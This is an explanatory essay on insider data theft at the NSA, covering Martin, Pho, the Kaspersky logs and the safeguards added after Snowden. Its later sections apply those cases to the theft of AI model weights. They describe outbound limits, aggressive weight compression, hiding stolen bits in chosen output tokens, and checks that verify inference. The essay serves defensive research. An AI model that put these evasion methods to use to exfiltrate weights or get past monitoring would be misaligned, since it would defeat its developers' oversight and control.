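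Kaspersky did find a 2015 signature that contained the word "secret". An analyst had written it to detect spyware that searched victims' computers for files with that word in their names. Kaspersky suggested that a spy watching the analyst's screen could have misread what he was doing. This might explain a misleading screenshot, but not the New York Times's account of Russian hackers sending what they found back to Russian intelligence. Former employees had also told Reuters that the company sometimes took harmless files from customers' computers to help identify suspected hackers. Reuters' *Kaspersky Lab Admits It Obtained a Suspected NSA Hacking Code* (2017) reports that a spokeswoman did not explicitly deny it.

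If the Russian government did get the files, there are several ways it could have done so.

- Kaspersky could have handed them over, willingly or under pressure. Steven Hall, who once ran the CIA's Russia operations, said the company's founder "knows he's at the mercy of Putin".
- The FSB, Russia's security service, could have intercepted them on the way to Kaspersky, whose data passed through Russian internet providers that are subject to state surveillance. Kaspersky said it encrypted the data. Andrei Soldatov, who studies Russian surveillance, doubted that this would keep the FSB out.
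- Hackers could have exploited a flaw in Kaspersky's software or broken into its network. The company said it had found no intruders except the Israelis.
- Someone could have used the backdoor, or other malware on the computer, without going through Kaspersky at all.
- The FSB could have taken the files while it was helping Kaspersky deal with the Israeli break-in. emptywheel's *On the Kaspersky Hack* (2017) raises this possibility without evidence for it.

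The US National Intelligence Council concluded in 2017 that the FSB had "probable access" to Kaspersky's customer databases and source code, according to the Post. That makes the routes through the company more plausible, but it is a judgement about the company as a whole and does not establish what happened to these files.

### Where the accounts conflict

The four main accounts disagree about when the files were taken, who had them at home and who obtained them.

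| Account | When | Who had the files at home | Who obtained them | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky Lab | September to November 2014 | An unnamed user near Baltimore | Kaspersky, and possibly whoever controlled the backdoor | The company's own logs, without the deleted archive |
| Lubold and Harris (Wall Street Journal) | 2015, discovered in spring 2016 | An NSA contractor | Hackers working for the Russian government | Unnamed people with knowledge of the matter |
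| Anchorage Daily News (New York Times) | Israeli break-in in 2014, no date for the theft | An NSA employee | Russian government hackers | Unnamed officials, who described screenshots |
| Los Angeles Times (Washington Post) | 2015 | A TAO employee | The Russian government, by an unknown route | Unnamed people familiar with the case |

Kaspersky thought the newspapers' sources had mixed up their dates, but both dates could be right. The antivirus program could have uploaded the archive in 2014, and Russian hackers could have gained access to the computer, or to Kaspersky's copy of the archive, the following year.

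Some later reports overstated how much the accounts agree. SecurityWeek wrote that Kaspersky had "confirmed the theft". The company had confirmed only that its software collected the files, and it said it had found no sign that they left its network. The US government has since released a heavily redacted 2017 intelligence memo on Kaspersky, according to Schneier on Security's *2017 ODNI Memo on Kaspersky Labs* (2024).

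### Whose computer it was

Kaspersky has never named the user. It said its software anonymises some customer information, and it disclosed only that the internet address appeared to belong to Verizon's home service in the Baltimore area. The company could probably identify the user from that address, as the emptywheel post on its report points out.

The court papers do not mention Kaspersky or Russian intelligence, according to the Reuters reporters Volz and Walcott. Krebs on Security (2017) noted that neither the charge nor the press release about Pho's plea says what happened to the files after he took them home. The link between Pho and Kaspersky comes from unnamed officials. One US intelligence official told Volz and Walcott that Pho was the NSA employee in the reports about Kaspersky, and officials told the New York Times the same. Their account also fits the Post's first report, reprinted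 in The Columbian, which described a Vietnamese man who had worked in TAO.

That identifies Pho as the man in the newspaper stories. Kaspersky told Reuters that it was assuming the computer in its logs was his. The assumption is probably right, since Pho lived near Baltimore and was taking files home throughout the autumn of 2014, and the archive looked like the work of someone who developed Equation Group tools. Dark Reading's *Ex-NSA Developer Gets 5 1/2-Year Prison Sentence* (2018) states as fact that attackers breached Pho's machine on 4 October 2014, but neither the officials nor Kaspersky went that far.

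### How the NSA found him

The government has not explained how it caught Pho, and the published accounts disagree. The Washington Post reported that the Israeli warning in 2015 set off a search for the source of the breach, which investigators narrowed to a TAO employee. The Wall Street Journal said the incident came to light only in the spring of 2016. Packet Storm's *NSA Employee Gets 66 Months After Bringing Home Hacking Tools*, which reproduces an Ars Technica report, says the NSA caught him in a sweep after the Shadow Brokers leaks, which began in August 2016.

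According to the court record, Pho admitted removing material until March 2015. The simplest explanation for such a definite end is that someone stopped him. The ipview blog says the FBI raided his home in 2015, and the Post said the NSA fired him that year. Both reports fit the Israeli account if the warning came early in the year. The sweep fits badly because it began about seventeen months after March 2015.

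The Journal's date could still be right if it refers to when the agency learned that Russia had the files rather than when it identified Pho. In that case, the Post would be wrong to say that learning Russia had the files led investigators to him.

In October 2017 the New York Times reported that the employee did not appear to have been charged. In December it said that Pho appeared to have been charged in March 2015. It may have mistaken the date he stopped taking files for the date he was charged. It also said he had worked in TAO until 2016, but the Post reported that he was dismissed in 2015.

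If the investigators found Pho in early 2015, Kaspersky's software had matched NSA tools on a computer near Baltimore about six months earlier.

### Out of the agency's sight

The NSA decides which programs its work computers run and which networks they join. The New York Times reported that the agency did not allow its analysts to use Kaspersky at work, largely because it had exploited antivirus software to hack foreign targets and knew that its adversaries did the same. That rule could not protect files on Pho's home computer, where he chose the software. If the computer in Kaspersky's report was his, he also switched off its antivirus protection and installed a backdoor, and the agency could not see either.

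Pho may not have known much more. Silent signatures show nothing on the screen, and in the autumn of 2014 Kaspersky had not yet announced that it was looking for these tools. The intelligence official who spoke to Volz and Walcott would not say whether Pho knew the software was vulnerable.

Outsiders could get the files without Pho handing them to anyone. Kaspersky admits that it had them, and US officials say the Russian government did too. Israeli intelligence had access to Kaspersky's network, and whoever controlled the backdoor may have had access to Pho's computer. Once Pho took the files home, their safety depended on a machine the NSA could not monitor and on the security of a company in Moscow.

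The Department of Homeland Security ordered federal agencies to remove Kaspersky products in September 2017, and Congress then banned their use in government by law. In June 2024 the Commerce Department extended the restrictions to private customers, barring new sales in the United States from July and software updates from the end of September.

Removing one supplier's antivirus software does not eliminate the risk. Rob Joyce, who ran TAO while Pho was taking files home, acknowledged that other companies' antivirus software could be misused in the same way. He objected to Kaspersky because it is subject to Russian law and the FSB.

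The kind of material Pho took also mattered. Antivirus software looks for hacking tools, and Kaspersky says its software collected the four marked documents only because they were in the same archive as the tools. Documents alone would not have matched its Equation Group signatures. If the Post's account is right, they would also have given the Israelis nothing to find on Kaspersky's network, and the NSA would have received no warning.

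## What "undetected" means, and what the NSA's safeguards could see

The New York Times reported in October 2016, soon after Harold Martin's case became public, that he had been taking material home "undetected" since the late 1990s, and that agency officials were chagrined to learn it. The word also fits Nghia Pho's case. It means that nobody stopped either man in time, but several different failures would look the same from outside.

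- No sensor exists. The shop has no camera over the stockroom door, so nothing could have registered the theft.
- A sensor makes a record, but nobody looks at it. The camera films the assistant every week and the tapes pile up in a cupboard.
- Someone dismisses an alert. A guard finds a box in the assistant's bag and believes his excuse.
- An alert arrives late. A stocktake reveals the loss three years afterwards.

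Each failure needs a different repair. More cameras would do nothing for a shop that already has a cupboard full of unwatched tapes.

### What the public record supports

For Martin, the public record establishes only that the NSA was alerted late. The agency learned about him in August 2016 through messages to Kaspersky, which its own safeguards did not help find.

There may have been no sensor to detect the paper he took. Investigators believe he hid some printed pages and walked out with them, according to officials quoted in the South China Morning Post. The printing itself may have been recorded, though. The U.S. government told the court that he appeared to have printed the email chain found in his car from an official account, and workplace printers normally log the name of each file and who printed it, as The Intercept (2026) explains. Nobody has said publicly whether a record of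 that job existed or whether anyone read it.

There is no public sign that Martin's copying triggered an alert, even one that was dismissed. James Lewis, a cybersecurity expert, told the Associated Press that the monitoring introduced after Snowden should have notified the NSA that someone was downloading material. "Maybe it notified them. We don't know," he said, adding that he doubted it (AP interview, reprinted in Claims Journal, 2016). Prosecutors wrote that Martin, as a trusted insider, had defeated "myriad, expensive controls", but they didn't name any.

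Less is known about Pho. Again, the most likely explanation is that an alert came late, whether from Israel or from the NSA's own investigation. If the computer in Kaspersky's logs was his, he had the files on removable drives, which suggests that he copied them onto drives at work. No official has said whether TAO's computers blocked such drives or recorded what he copied, or whether his job allowed him to use the drives.

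The silence about alerts is weak evidence that none occurred. The NSA would have good reason to keep quiet about a warning it had missed, and prosecutors in a retention case do not have to explain how the defendant got the material past the guards.

The record is better on time to discovery, the time from the first removal until the organisation learns of it. Martin's was about 17 to 20 years, depending on when he began. Robert Hur put it at more than 20 years in a Justice Department statement when Martin pleaded guilty. Pho's was about five years if the NSA found him in early 2015, or about six if it didn't find him until spring 2016.

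Neither figure measures the safeguards well. If Martin's account had sent no messages, he might have gone on for years longer under the same safeguards.

### What the NSA promised after Snowden

Between August 2012 and May 2013, Edward Snowden copied about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents out of NSA systems while working as a contractor in Hawaii. In June 2013, the month the first disclosures appeared, the agency began Secure the Net, a programme of 40 measures to tighten control over computers and data and to watch staff more closely. The director wanted all 40 finished by June 2015, but that month the NSA told the congressional intelligence committees that it had completed 34.

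Congress asked the Defense Department's inspector general, the department's internal watchdog, to check. The resulting audit, *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016), is dated 29 August 2016, the day prosecutors charged Martin. A redacted version first became public in June 2017, after a freedom of information request, according to Government Executive (2017).

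The auditors examined seven measures that they thought mattered most for protecting the network against insiders. The NSA had carried out two effectively and two in part. It had failed to carry out three effectively:

- using technology to monitor everything that privileged users do (these are people, such as system administrators, whose access goes beyond what normal work requires);
- cutting the number of privileged users;
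- cutting the number of data transfer agents, the staff authorised to move data on and off computers with removable media.

Before the programme began, the NSA did not know how many privileged users or transfer agents it had. It had tracked privileged users on a spreadsheet that it no longer possessed, and its list of transfer agents had become corrupted in the months before Snowden's disclosures. It still reported reductions in both groups, but did not give the auditors the before-and-after figures they repeatedly asked for. The agency then made people reapply for these powers, and the number of approvals in both groups kept rising.

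The NSA removed privileged access from people who did not need it, and the auditors counted that as a success. But the total number of privileged users still rose after re-enrolment began, although FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) credits the agency with cutting the number of its system administrators.

An NSA official told the auditors that the agency had been more concerned with taking action than with assessing particular risks. The agency's managers objected to this statement in the audit report, saying that they had acted under great urgency and that no plan could wholly remove the threat. The auditors agreed on both points but kept the statement because they thought the agency should still have had a strategy.

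Martin worked at the NSA during much of this period. A CNN report on GantNews notes that much of the material he was accused of stealing predates Snowden's disclosures, which is a fair defence of the new controls. But the document he pleaded guilty to keeping is a briefing from March 2014, nine months after Secure the Net began, so he must have taken at least that one while the agency was tightening its rules.

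### How an insider gets past each safeguard

Limiting people's access to what their work requires should be the first obstacle. A computer system can refuse a request for a file outside someone's work and record the attempt. But it won't refuse someone who takes files his job already lets him read, and system administrators need wide access to keep the machines running. The material Martin had also included a plan for an operation in which he had no part. Either a system let him open it or he got it some other way.

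Two-stage authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, has a similar limit. It can stop an outsider with a stolen password, but not an insider using his own account. The auditors found that the agency had not extended it to all its high-risk users.

Limits on removable drives can do more, because a computer can refuse an unknown drive and report the attempt. The NSA was still approving more transfer agents in March 2015, so CNN overstated the change when it reported that the intelligence agencies had eliminated thumb drives after the leaks by Snowden and by Chelsea Manning, an army analyst. A thief can get around the limits by becoming a transfer agent or persuading one to copy something for him.

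The NSA's inspector general has repeatedly found that staff do not properly scan removable media for viruses. The Hill's *NSA watchdog finds ‘many issues of non-compliance’ in agency’s data handling* described this finding in 2018, and ClearanceJobs (2019) reported it again. Christopher Burgess, a former CIA officer, listed it in his account of a later inspection, along with unfinished work on managing removable media that was due to begin by the end of 2021. A virus scan looks for harmful files coming in and would not stop a secret document going out. The finding shows that staff were careless with removable drives, but not which gap either man used.

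Logs of copying and printing are the safeguard best suited to catching someone in Martin's position. They can show who opened a file, when he printed it and sometimes what was on the page. But they cannot show whether a developer copying source code needs it for his work, and they are useful only if someone reads them.

Some NSA computers did not have this monitoring. The Defense Department inspector general's *The National Security Agency Enterprise* (2017), a later audit that is mostly redacted, recommends identifying every desktop on the agency's network and deciding how to monitor those where nobody was tracking user activity. The auditors also wanted regular tests to ensure the monitoring software was running and reporting. They classed the recommendation as unresolved, meaning the NSA had not agreed to it or had not proposed anything that would satisfy them.

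Searches at exits could catch paper and drives that computer monitoring misses. The NSA ran random inspections at the entrances and exits of its buildings. According to an unredacted heading in the 2017 audit, it carried out fewer of them after starting a successor programme to Secure the Net, but the figures and the explanation are redacted.

Even infrequent searches could catch someone who carried things out for twenty years. If Martin took something out once a week, he would have made about 1,000 trips in that time. If guards searched one departure in a hundred and always recognised what they found, his chance of never being caught would be about 1 in 23,000. If they searched one in a thousand, it would be about 37%. So if he carried things out that often, either searches were very rare or guards missed what he had, and a thumb drive is easy to miss. He may also have made far fewer trips,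 carrying more each time.

Bill Evanina, then the government's top counterintelligence official, told the Associated Press that he opposed body and package searches because they would damage the trust of some four million Americans with security clearances.

Two-person rules prevent anyone from being alone with the most sensitive equipment. At the NSA they covered data centres and machine rooms, where one person could copy a great deal from a server in a few minutes. The 2016 auditors found unlocked server racks at three of the four sites they visited, and the NSA's inspector general was still reporting poor compliance in 2019. Defense One (2019) also reported that the agency had missed a December 2017 target for one set of new controls and hoped to have a prototype by December 2020. The rule did not apply at employees' own desks, so even perfect compliance would not have affected someone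 copying files there.

Periodic clearance reviews examine the person rather than the data. Investigators check for debts, arrests, drinking and other trouble that might make someone unreliable or open to pressure, but they can miss even fairly simple facts. GAO, Congress's audit office, found that investigators relied mainly on applicants to report their own federal tax debts. The main backup was credit reports, which show such a debt only if the tax authority has filed a lien, or legal claim, on the person's property.

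### The warning signs in Martin's record

In late October 2016, the New York Times reported that Martin had kept his clearance despite heavy drinking, a drunk-driving arrest, two divorces, unpaid tax bills and a charge of computer harassment. He had also once posed as a police officer in a traffic dispute. The newspaper said such events should have led to closer scrutiny under the clearance rules.

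Some of this was easy to find. Government Executive's *Data-Theft Arrest Shows that Insider Threat Remains Despite Post-Snowden Security Improvements* (2016) mentions an $8,997 lien on Martin's home in 2000. If it was for federal tax, a credit report should have shown it. The Associated Press was more cautious about the arrest, noting that the 2006 court record involved someone of the same name.

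These signs are the closest thing in the public record to a dismissed alert, but they concerned his character and finances, not classified material. About 1.3 million Americans then held Top Secret clearances. Many of them must have been divorced or behind on their taxes, and very few were stealing documents. The harassment charge and the police episode were much less common, and a reviewer could reasonably have given them more weight. But closer scrutiny of his life would have caught the thefts only if it had led someone to look at his printing, his bag or his house.

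Reviews have since become more frequent. Under continuous evaluation, which was not in place in 2014, automated checks look for new debts or arrests between formal reviews. According to Government Executive, by 2016 this covered almost all intelligence agency staff and contractors with Top Secret clearance. It was still incomplete across the Defense Department, where Martin was then working.

### Thirty thousand staff and one thief

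Gathering more signals creates its own problem, because most of them will be false. Suppose an agency has 30,000 staff, one of whom is a thief, and its monitoring software flags anyone who copies an unusual amount of data. Each day the software wrongly flags 1% of honest staff, and it always flags the thief when he copies something.

On a day when he does, the software produces about 300 false alerts and one true one, so each person on the list has about a 1 in 301 chance of being the thief. If checking an alert takes half an hour, checking them all takes about 150 hours, a full day's work for about 19 analysts. In a year of 250 working days, the rule produces about 75,000 false alerts. If they fall at random, 92% of honest staff will be flagged at least once.

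Analysts in that office will quickly learn that most alerts are false alarms. If the agency hires fewer than 19 analysts, some alerts will go unread. If it hires enough to read them all, the analysts will become very good at finding innocent explanations, and the thief will probably have one ready. Either way, the agency would fail to catch him despite having a sensor and an accurate alert.

Combining signals reduces false alarms. If a second rule also flags 1% of honest staff, and its errors are independent of the first rule's, only about three honest people a day will trigger both. Counting repeat alerts also helps, because chance alone will rarely flag the same honest person five times in a month.

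In practice the two rules' mistakes would not be independent, because administrators and developers move large files for work and would trip both rules day after day. The agency would probably exempt them or raise their thresholds, but Martin and Pho had technical jobs of this kind. Software that compares people with their own past behaviour would also have no honest period to use for someone who had taken files home since his first month.

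### The official reply

In November 2016, Evanina told the Associated Press, "I believe the reforms are working very well." He said the effort since Snowden had uncovered improper activity, but he would not describe it. He also conceded that anyone who decided to steal government data "will be successful at it". These claims could both be true if the reforms catch careless or troubled employees but not determined ones. Nobody outside government could check whether that was so without details of the activity uncovered.

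In 2019 Marlisa Smith, the NSA's director of security and counterintelligence, told Abdollah and Tucker that the agency had increased its monitoring of employees, but that insider risk would "never be down to zero".

Martin's employer dismissed him when it learned of his arrest. Booz Allen Hamilton (2016) announced a review of its security, personnel and management practices by Robert Mueller, the former FBI director, who had begun on 19 October. The company later told the Associated Press that since the arrest it had improved its vetting of new staff and put managers in closer touch with the people under them. Such changes might help it spot an employee in trouble, but they would not show what that employee was copying. A contractor's staff also do much of their work on the government's computers, where the agency is better placed to monitor them.

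### The contractor arrested in January 2026

A recent prosecution suggests that some of the monitoring now works. Aurelio Luis Perez-Lugones, a system administrator for a contracting firm in Maryland, had worked as a government contractor for about two decades and held a Top Secret clearance, according to the Justice Department. Prosecutors allege that from at least October 2025 he searched classified databases without authorisation, took screenshots of intelligence reports and pasted them into Word documents.

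An ordinary print log would not have revealed what was in the screenshots, because it would have shown only a generic file name. One of his files allegedly appeared as "Microsoft Word - Document1". But his employer could retrieve copies of the printed pages, according to the FBI affidavit quoted in Slashdot's *FBI's Washington Post Investigation Shows How Your Printer Can Snitch On You*. The Justice Department said the authorities watched him view and print national defense information in his cubicle on 8 January 2026. They arrested him the same day.

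Prosecutors also accuse Perez-Lugones of passing secrets to a reporter. On 14 January FBI agents searched the home of Hannah Natanson of the Washington Post and took her phone, two laptops and other devices. The judge who approved the warrant later summarised the government's case in a *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, 2026). The government alleges that Perez-Lugones gave Natanson classified information several times and that it appeared in her articles days later.

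ClearanceJobs reports that the contracting firm detected the activity itself, and takes this as a sign of an active insider-risk programme. That may be right, but the order of events is unclear. The administration had been hunting for leakers since early 2025, and Natanson's articles may have prompted someone to check the print records. In that case, the system had recorded his printing all along, but the firm checked the records only after the newspaper had published the information.

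| Person | First known removal | Discovery | Interval | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martin | Late 1990s | August 2016 | 17 to 20 years | Messages to Kaspersky |
| Pho | About 2010 | 2015 or 2016 | 5 to 6 years | Disputed, possibly a warning from Israel |
| Snowden | August 2012 | June 2013 | About 10 months | Publication |
| Perez-Lugones (alleged) | October 2025 | January 2026 | About 3 months | His employer, possibly after publication |

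The intervals get shorter down the table, but four cases cannot establish a trend. The two shortest come from cases in which a newspaper published the material, which gave investigators a reason to look for the source. Martin and Pho kept the material they took at home. In the latest case, too, discovery came after information had got out. The FBI agent seeking the warrant wrote in the U.S. government's *In re Washington Post search unsealing Redacted warrant affidavit* (2026) that Natanson's devices might hold classified information she had not yet published.

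The table also includes only people the government has caught. Someone who began taking files home in 2020 and has kept them there undetected would not appear in it.

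## How model weights could leave, and whether volume would give it away

The NSA had to spot stolen documents among millions that its staff read as part of their jobs. Model weights are simpler to watch, because one model's weights fill a few very large files and the company knows exactly what is in them. Every group of servers that answers customers holds a copy, and programs read the weights all day, but people rarely need to open the files.

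An analyst who opens forty reports in a morning may just be doing her job, but an engineer has very few innocent reasons to copy a full set of weights to a laptop. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the US research organisation RAND (2024) argued that most uses of weights do not require flexible permission to read them, so a company can put them behind an interface that runs the model without handing over the files. The NSA could not do the same with briefings, because people have to read them to use them.

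RAND also wrote that the size of the files makes copying them easier to monitor or prevent, but it listed this as a technical assumption and did not test it. It also pointed out that customers expect to reach the model online at any hour, so the company has to leave a channel open between the outside world and the servers that hold its most valuable files. The NSA does not have this difficulty with its internal documents.

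### How large a copy is

Most companies that sell access to their best models do not say how large those models are, but the French company Mistral does. Mistral (2026) lists its Large 4 model at 1.05 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. Anyone may download this model, but its size gives a realistic idea of how large a model worth stealing might be.

The size of the files depends on how many bits the company uses to store each number. More bits make each number more precise. Rounding the numbers to fewer bits makes the model cheaper to run but somewhat lowers its quality.

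| Bits per number | Size of a 1.05-trillion-parameter model |
|---|---|
| 16 | 2.1 terabytes |
| 8 | 1.05 terabytes |
| 4 | About 0.5 terabytes |

Companies commonly serve models in rounded form, so a thief may find one of the smaller copies already made. He cannot save space by taking only the parameters in use. Mistral lists 52 billion "active" parameters for its model because the model uses only a small part of itself for each piece of text. Different text uses different parts, so the thief would need them all.

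The 4-bit copy fits on a pocket-sized one-terabyte portable drive. Copying it would take about nine minutes at one gigabyte a second, a speed that fast portable drives reach. The 16-bit copy fits on a four-terabyte drive. The fifty terabytes that prosecutors first estimated for Harold Martin's devices would have held more than twenty 16-bit copies.

### Limiting what can leave the network

An outbound limit caps the amount of data, of any kind, that may leave a protected network in a given time. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) explains why this works. If only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, an attacker cannot have taken more than 10 gigabytes, no matter how he got in. The limit holds even if nobody recognises the weights. Encrypting them would defeat a filter that searches for known content, but it would not make them smaller.

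The limit is practical only because the weights are large and ordinary output is small. If each customer receives ten pages of text a day, or about 30 kilobytes, a group of servers with a thousand customers sends out 30 megabytes a day. If the company capped the group at that amount, a thief who replaced every reply with stolen data would need about 91 years to remove one terabyte.

The table shows how long a copy takes to leave at three speeds.

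| Speed | 0.5 terabytes | 1 terabyte | 2.1 terabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 7 minutes | 13 minutes | 28 minutes |
| 10 megabits a second | 5 days | 9 days | 19 days |
| 10 gigabytes a day | 50 days | 100 days | 210 days |

A thief copying one terabyte at 10 gigabits a second, an ordinary speed inside a data centre, would finish before most security teams could respond to an alert. The same theft would take more than three months at 10 gigabytes a day, which was Martin's average rate if he took the maximum of fifty terabytes.

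These speeds fit the three groups of thefts described in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025). Some thefts finish before people can intervene. Others take days or weeks, which gives staff a chance to stop them. The slowest take months or years, by which time the model may no longer be worth having. An outbound limit slows thefts, moving them from the first group towards the last.

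A limit on outgoing traffic does not by itself alert anyone that a theft is under way. The NSA had at least 17 years to catch Martin taking documents home, but nothing drew its attention to him. A company therefore also needs an alarm that goes off when traffic nears the limit. Such an alarm should produce fewer false alerts than software that watches people, because a server that does one job behaves much more predictably than an employee. If a server that normally sends 30 megabytes a day suddenly sends a terabyte, its output has risen more than 30,000-fold.

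### What gets round a limit

The first problem with a limit on outbound data is scale. A service with 100 million customers, each receiving 30 kilobytes of text a day, sends out three terabytes daily. A single cap for the whole company would have to be at least that high, and a one-terabyte model could leave under that cap in eight hours. The company therefore has to cap each group of servers separately and also add up what they send.

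Outgoing traffic has to be added up across servers because a thief can divide the files among them. Rinberg and Karvonen's paper gives the example of 10,000 servers that each leak a ten-thousandth of the weights. For a one-terabyte model, that is 100 megabytes per server. If the same servers shared the 100 million customers equally, each would ordinarily send 300 megabytes a day, so the stolen data could fit within a normal day's traffic on every server. The paper suggests only letting messages out in reply to incoming requests. The thief would then have to keep sending requests from accounts the company can investigate.

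Legitimate large transfers are harder to deal with. A company moves complete sets of weights whenever it opens a new data centre, makes a backup or releases a model through a cloud provider. The limit needs exceptions for these transfers, and someone who can approve an exception, or pass off a theft as one, can send everything at full speed. Rinberg and colleagues also list development machines and backup systems as places weights could leave from, since a developer with valid credentials could copy a full set to outside storage.

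A limit on outbound traffic can't stop someone from carrying weights out on a drive, because the data never crosses the network. Nghia Pho probably used removable drives, and Martin had many at home. Much of the research on stealing weights excludes this route. The 2025 paper assumes that nobody has unrestricted physical access to the hardware. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker is not a physical insider and so cannot copy weights to a USB drive. These results apply to hackers working over a network, and are of little help in assessing theft by an employee like Martin or Pho.

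### Shrinking the weights

The obvious way for a thief on the network to stay under a cap is to make the files smaller. Companies already compress models, but they need the compressed version to run quickly, whereas a thief can accept one that does not run at all until he has repaired it. Brown and colleagues tested how much further compression could go under this looser requirement. They grouped similar weights, stored an approximation of each group, and then briefly trained the rebuilt model to recover what it had lost.

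They tried this on Qwen2-1.5B, a small model with 1.5 billion parameters, and tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects. The original model scored 56.5%. After compression to 1.15 bits per parameter and retraining, it scored 54.9%. The retraining used a billion tokens (pieces of words), about 0.01% of the model's original training data. A model with random starting weights that received the same training scored 25.6%, no better than guessing, so the compressed weights had preserved the original model's knowledge.

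Going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to fourteenfold compression than the sixteenfold the paper reports, and a thief who found a 4-bit copy could shrink it only about three and a half times. Still, at 1.15 bits per parameter, a model the size of Mistral Large 4 would be about 150 gigabytes, and a thief taking 10 gigabytes a day could copy all of it in 15 days.

Nobody has shown that a model of that size would still perform well after such compression. The results were much worse on Qwen2-7B, about five times larger than the first model. Its score fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at 1.52 bits and to 65.5% at 3.01 bits, where an existing compression method did just as well. The researchers retrained this model on only 50 million tokens, a twentieth of the earlier amount, which may explain much of the loss. A well-funded thief could afford far more retraining.

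The paper also suggests that Llama-3-70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, might be compressed 160-fold. That figure is based on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, because the researchers lacked the computing power to fully test the resulting model. The strongest compression they tested on the exam was about 28-fold, on Qwen2-1.5B, and it lowered the score by eight points. They compressed a family of smaller models called Pythia further, but measured only how well those models predicted text after retraining.

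### How much the other assumptions matter

Brown and colleagues include compression in a simple model of a theft, in which the thief controls a server and hides stolen data in the replies to accounts he has created. The number of days he needs is the size of the compressed weights divided by the amount of hidden data that leaves each day. They assume an AI model of 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits (3.6 terabytes before compression), up to 200,000 accounts, and hidden data making up at most a tenth of what those accounts receive.

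The table shows the times calculated from these upper values, for the full weights and for weights compressed 32-fold. Each line includes everything in the lines above it.

| What each account receives in a day | Full weights | Compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| One image | 118 days | 4 days |
| Thirty minutes of speech | 6 days | 4 hours |
| Thirty minutes of video | 4 hours | 7 minutes |

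Adding one image a day to the text makes the theft about fifty times faster, a larger speedup than compression gives, so a company that limits only the size of its weights files addresses the smaller part of the problem. The paper suggests keeping the language model on machines that send out only text, and producing images, speech and video elsewhere. Those machines would then have a much lower limit on outgoing data.

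The paper's estimates of whether the thief gets caught are weaker than its compression results, because the compression was measured and the daily chance of detection is a guess. Brown and colleagues assume a 0.1% chance of detection each day, which gives the thief an 83% chance of finishing a 188-day theft unnoticed. If the daily chance were 1%, his chance of finishing would fall to about 15%. They call their value "highly situational" and acknowledge that they held it fixed even though a busier thief might be easier to detect.

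They also tested defences that change the weights. Training a model to resist compression made it only 3 to 10% harder to compress. Regularly rearranging the weights, so that pieces stolen at different times would not fit together, worked badly because a thief could undo much of the rearrangement.

A hidden watermark did better. The researchers altered one layer of a model to carry a 128-bit label recording when and where the copy was made, which took a tenth of a second. They could still read the whole label after further training, but they did not test whether someone could deliberately remove it. A watermark cannot stop a theft or reveal one in progress, but it could help a company that later obtained the stolen files work out which server they came from. No one has publicly established this for the NSA's tools from Kaspersky's logs or the Shadow Brokers' releases.

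### Shrinking the replies

The company can compress its legitimate output too, and then lower the limit without inconveniencing customers. Text shrinks far more than weights do, because a language model can predict most of it and the sender has to transmit only what the model gets wrong.

Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues measured how much a model could compress recorded conversations between people and chatbots. A general-purpose model reduced the text to 18% of its original size, and versions trained on particular subjects, such as computer code or fiction, reduced it to 9%. The customer's machine would need the same model to decompress the text, and both machines must calculate identical probabilities. That is hard to guarantee, because small rounding differences can garble everything that follows.

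A tenfold cut in output roughly offsets the fourteenfold compression that Brown and colleagues achieved on their small model. The researchers cut output further by having a weaker model draft an answer and write ten yes-or-no questions about it. The stronger model replies with ten bits, and the weaker model revises its draft. Of the problems that only the stronger model had got right, this corrected 23 to 72% on the easier tests and 7 to 38% on the harder ones.

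The weaker model achieved much of that improvement on its own. On a set of school mathematics questions, it corrected 19% of such problems by answering its own questions, and 23% with the stronger model's help. In the main experiments the stronger model could also see the correct answer, which it would not have in real use. The arrangement would protect the best model's weights very well, because the machine holding them would send out a few bits at a time, but customers would get noticeably worse answers.

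### Checking the outgoing text

A limit on how much data leaves cannot distinguish a genuine reply from one carrying stolen data. The 2025 paper by Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues addresses this problem. A language model writes one token at a time by calculating a probability for every possible next token, and the software then uses random numbers to pick one. A thief who controls the server can choose the tokens himself, so that the choice between two equally natural words carries one bit of the weights without looking odd to a reader.

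The company can catch this because the random numbers come from a starting value called a seed. A second, trusted machine with the same model, text and seed should pick the same tokens, so a difference is suspicious. A few differences are innocent, because computers that add the same numbers in a different order can round them differently. The researchers estimate that this could change about 2% of tokens.

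Their method works out which tokens the checking machine would accept at each point. If it would accept only one, the thief can't use that token to send any information, and if it would accept two, he can send one bit. The total is the most he could smuggle out without being flagged. The researchers tested the method on 500 prompts from real conversations, with models of up to 30 billion parameters. For the largest model, they held the leak below 0.5% of what it could otherwise have been.

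Stealing a one-terabyte model from a service that sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. If the thief also compressed the weights fourteenfold, that would fall to about two weeks. The paper is inconsistent about the false-alarm rate, giving it as under 1% in the abstract and 0.01% in the list of contributions.

Checking takes little computing time, because a model can process a finished text much faster than it can write one, and the company needs to check only a random sample. If 1% of replies carried stolen data, 460 random checks would give a 99% chance of including at least one. But the method works only if the thief can't access the checking machine or the logs and doesn't know which replies the company will check.

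The paper left open how to turn suspicious tokens into an alarm. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tried the simplest rule, which raises an alarm at the first token that the earlier method classes as dangerous. Over a run of 250 replies, this rule flagged honest traffic at least 98% of the time, and it missed one kind of theft completely. A security team using it would have the same trouble as the analysts in the imaginary agency with 300 false alerts a day.

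Their alternative keeps a running score. A mismatch counts for more when the checking machine rated one choice well above the others, because rounding errors cannot easily explain it. Replies with such mismatches raise the score, others tend to lower it, and the alarm goes off at 200. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the test runs, provided that honest traffic stays similar to the traffic the company used to set it up.

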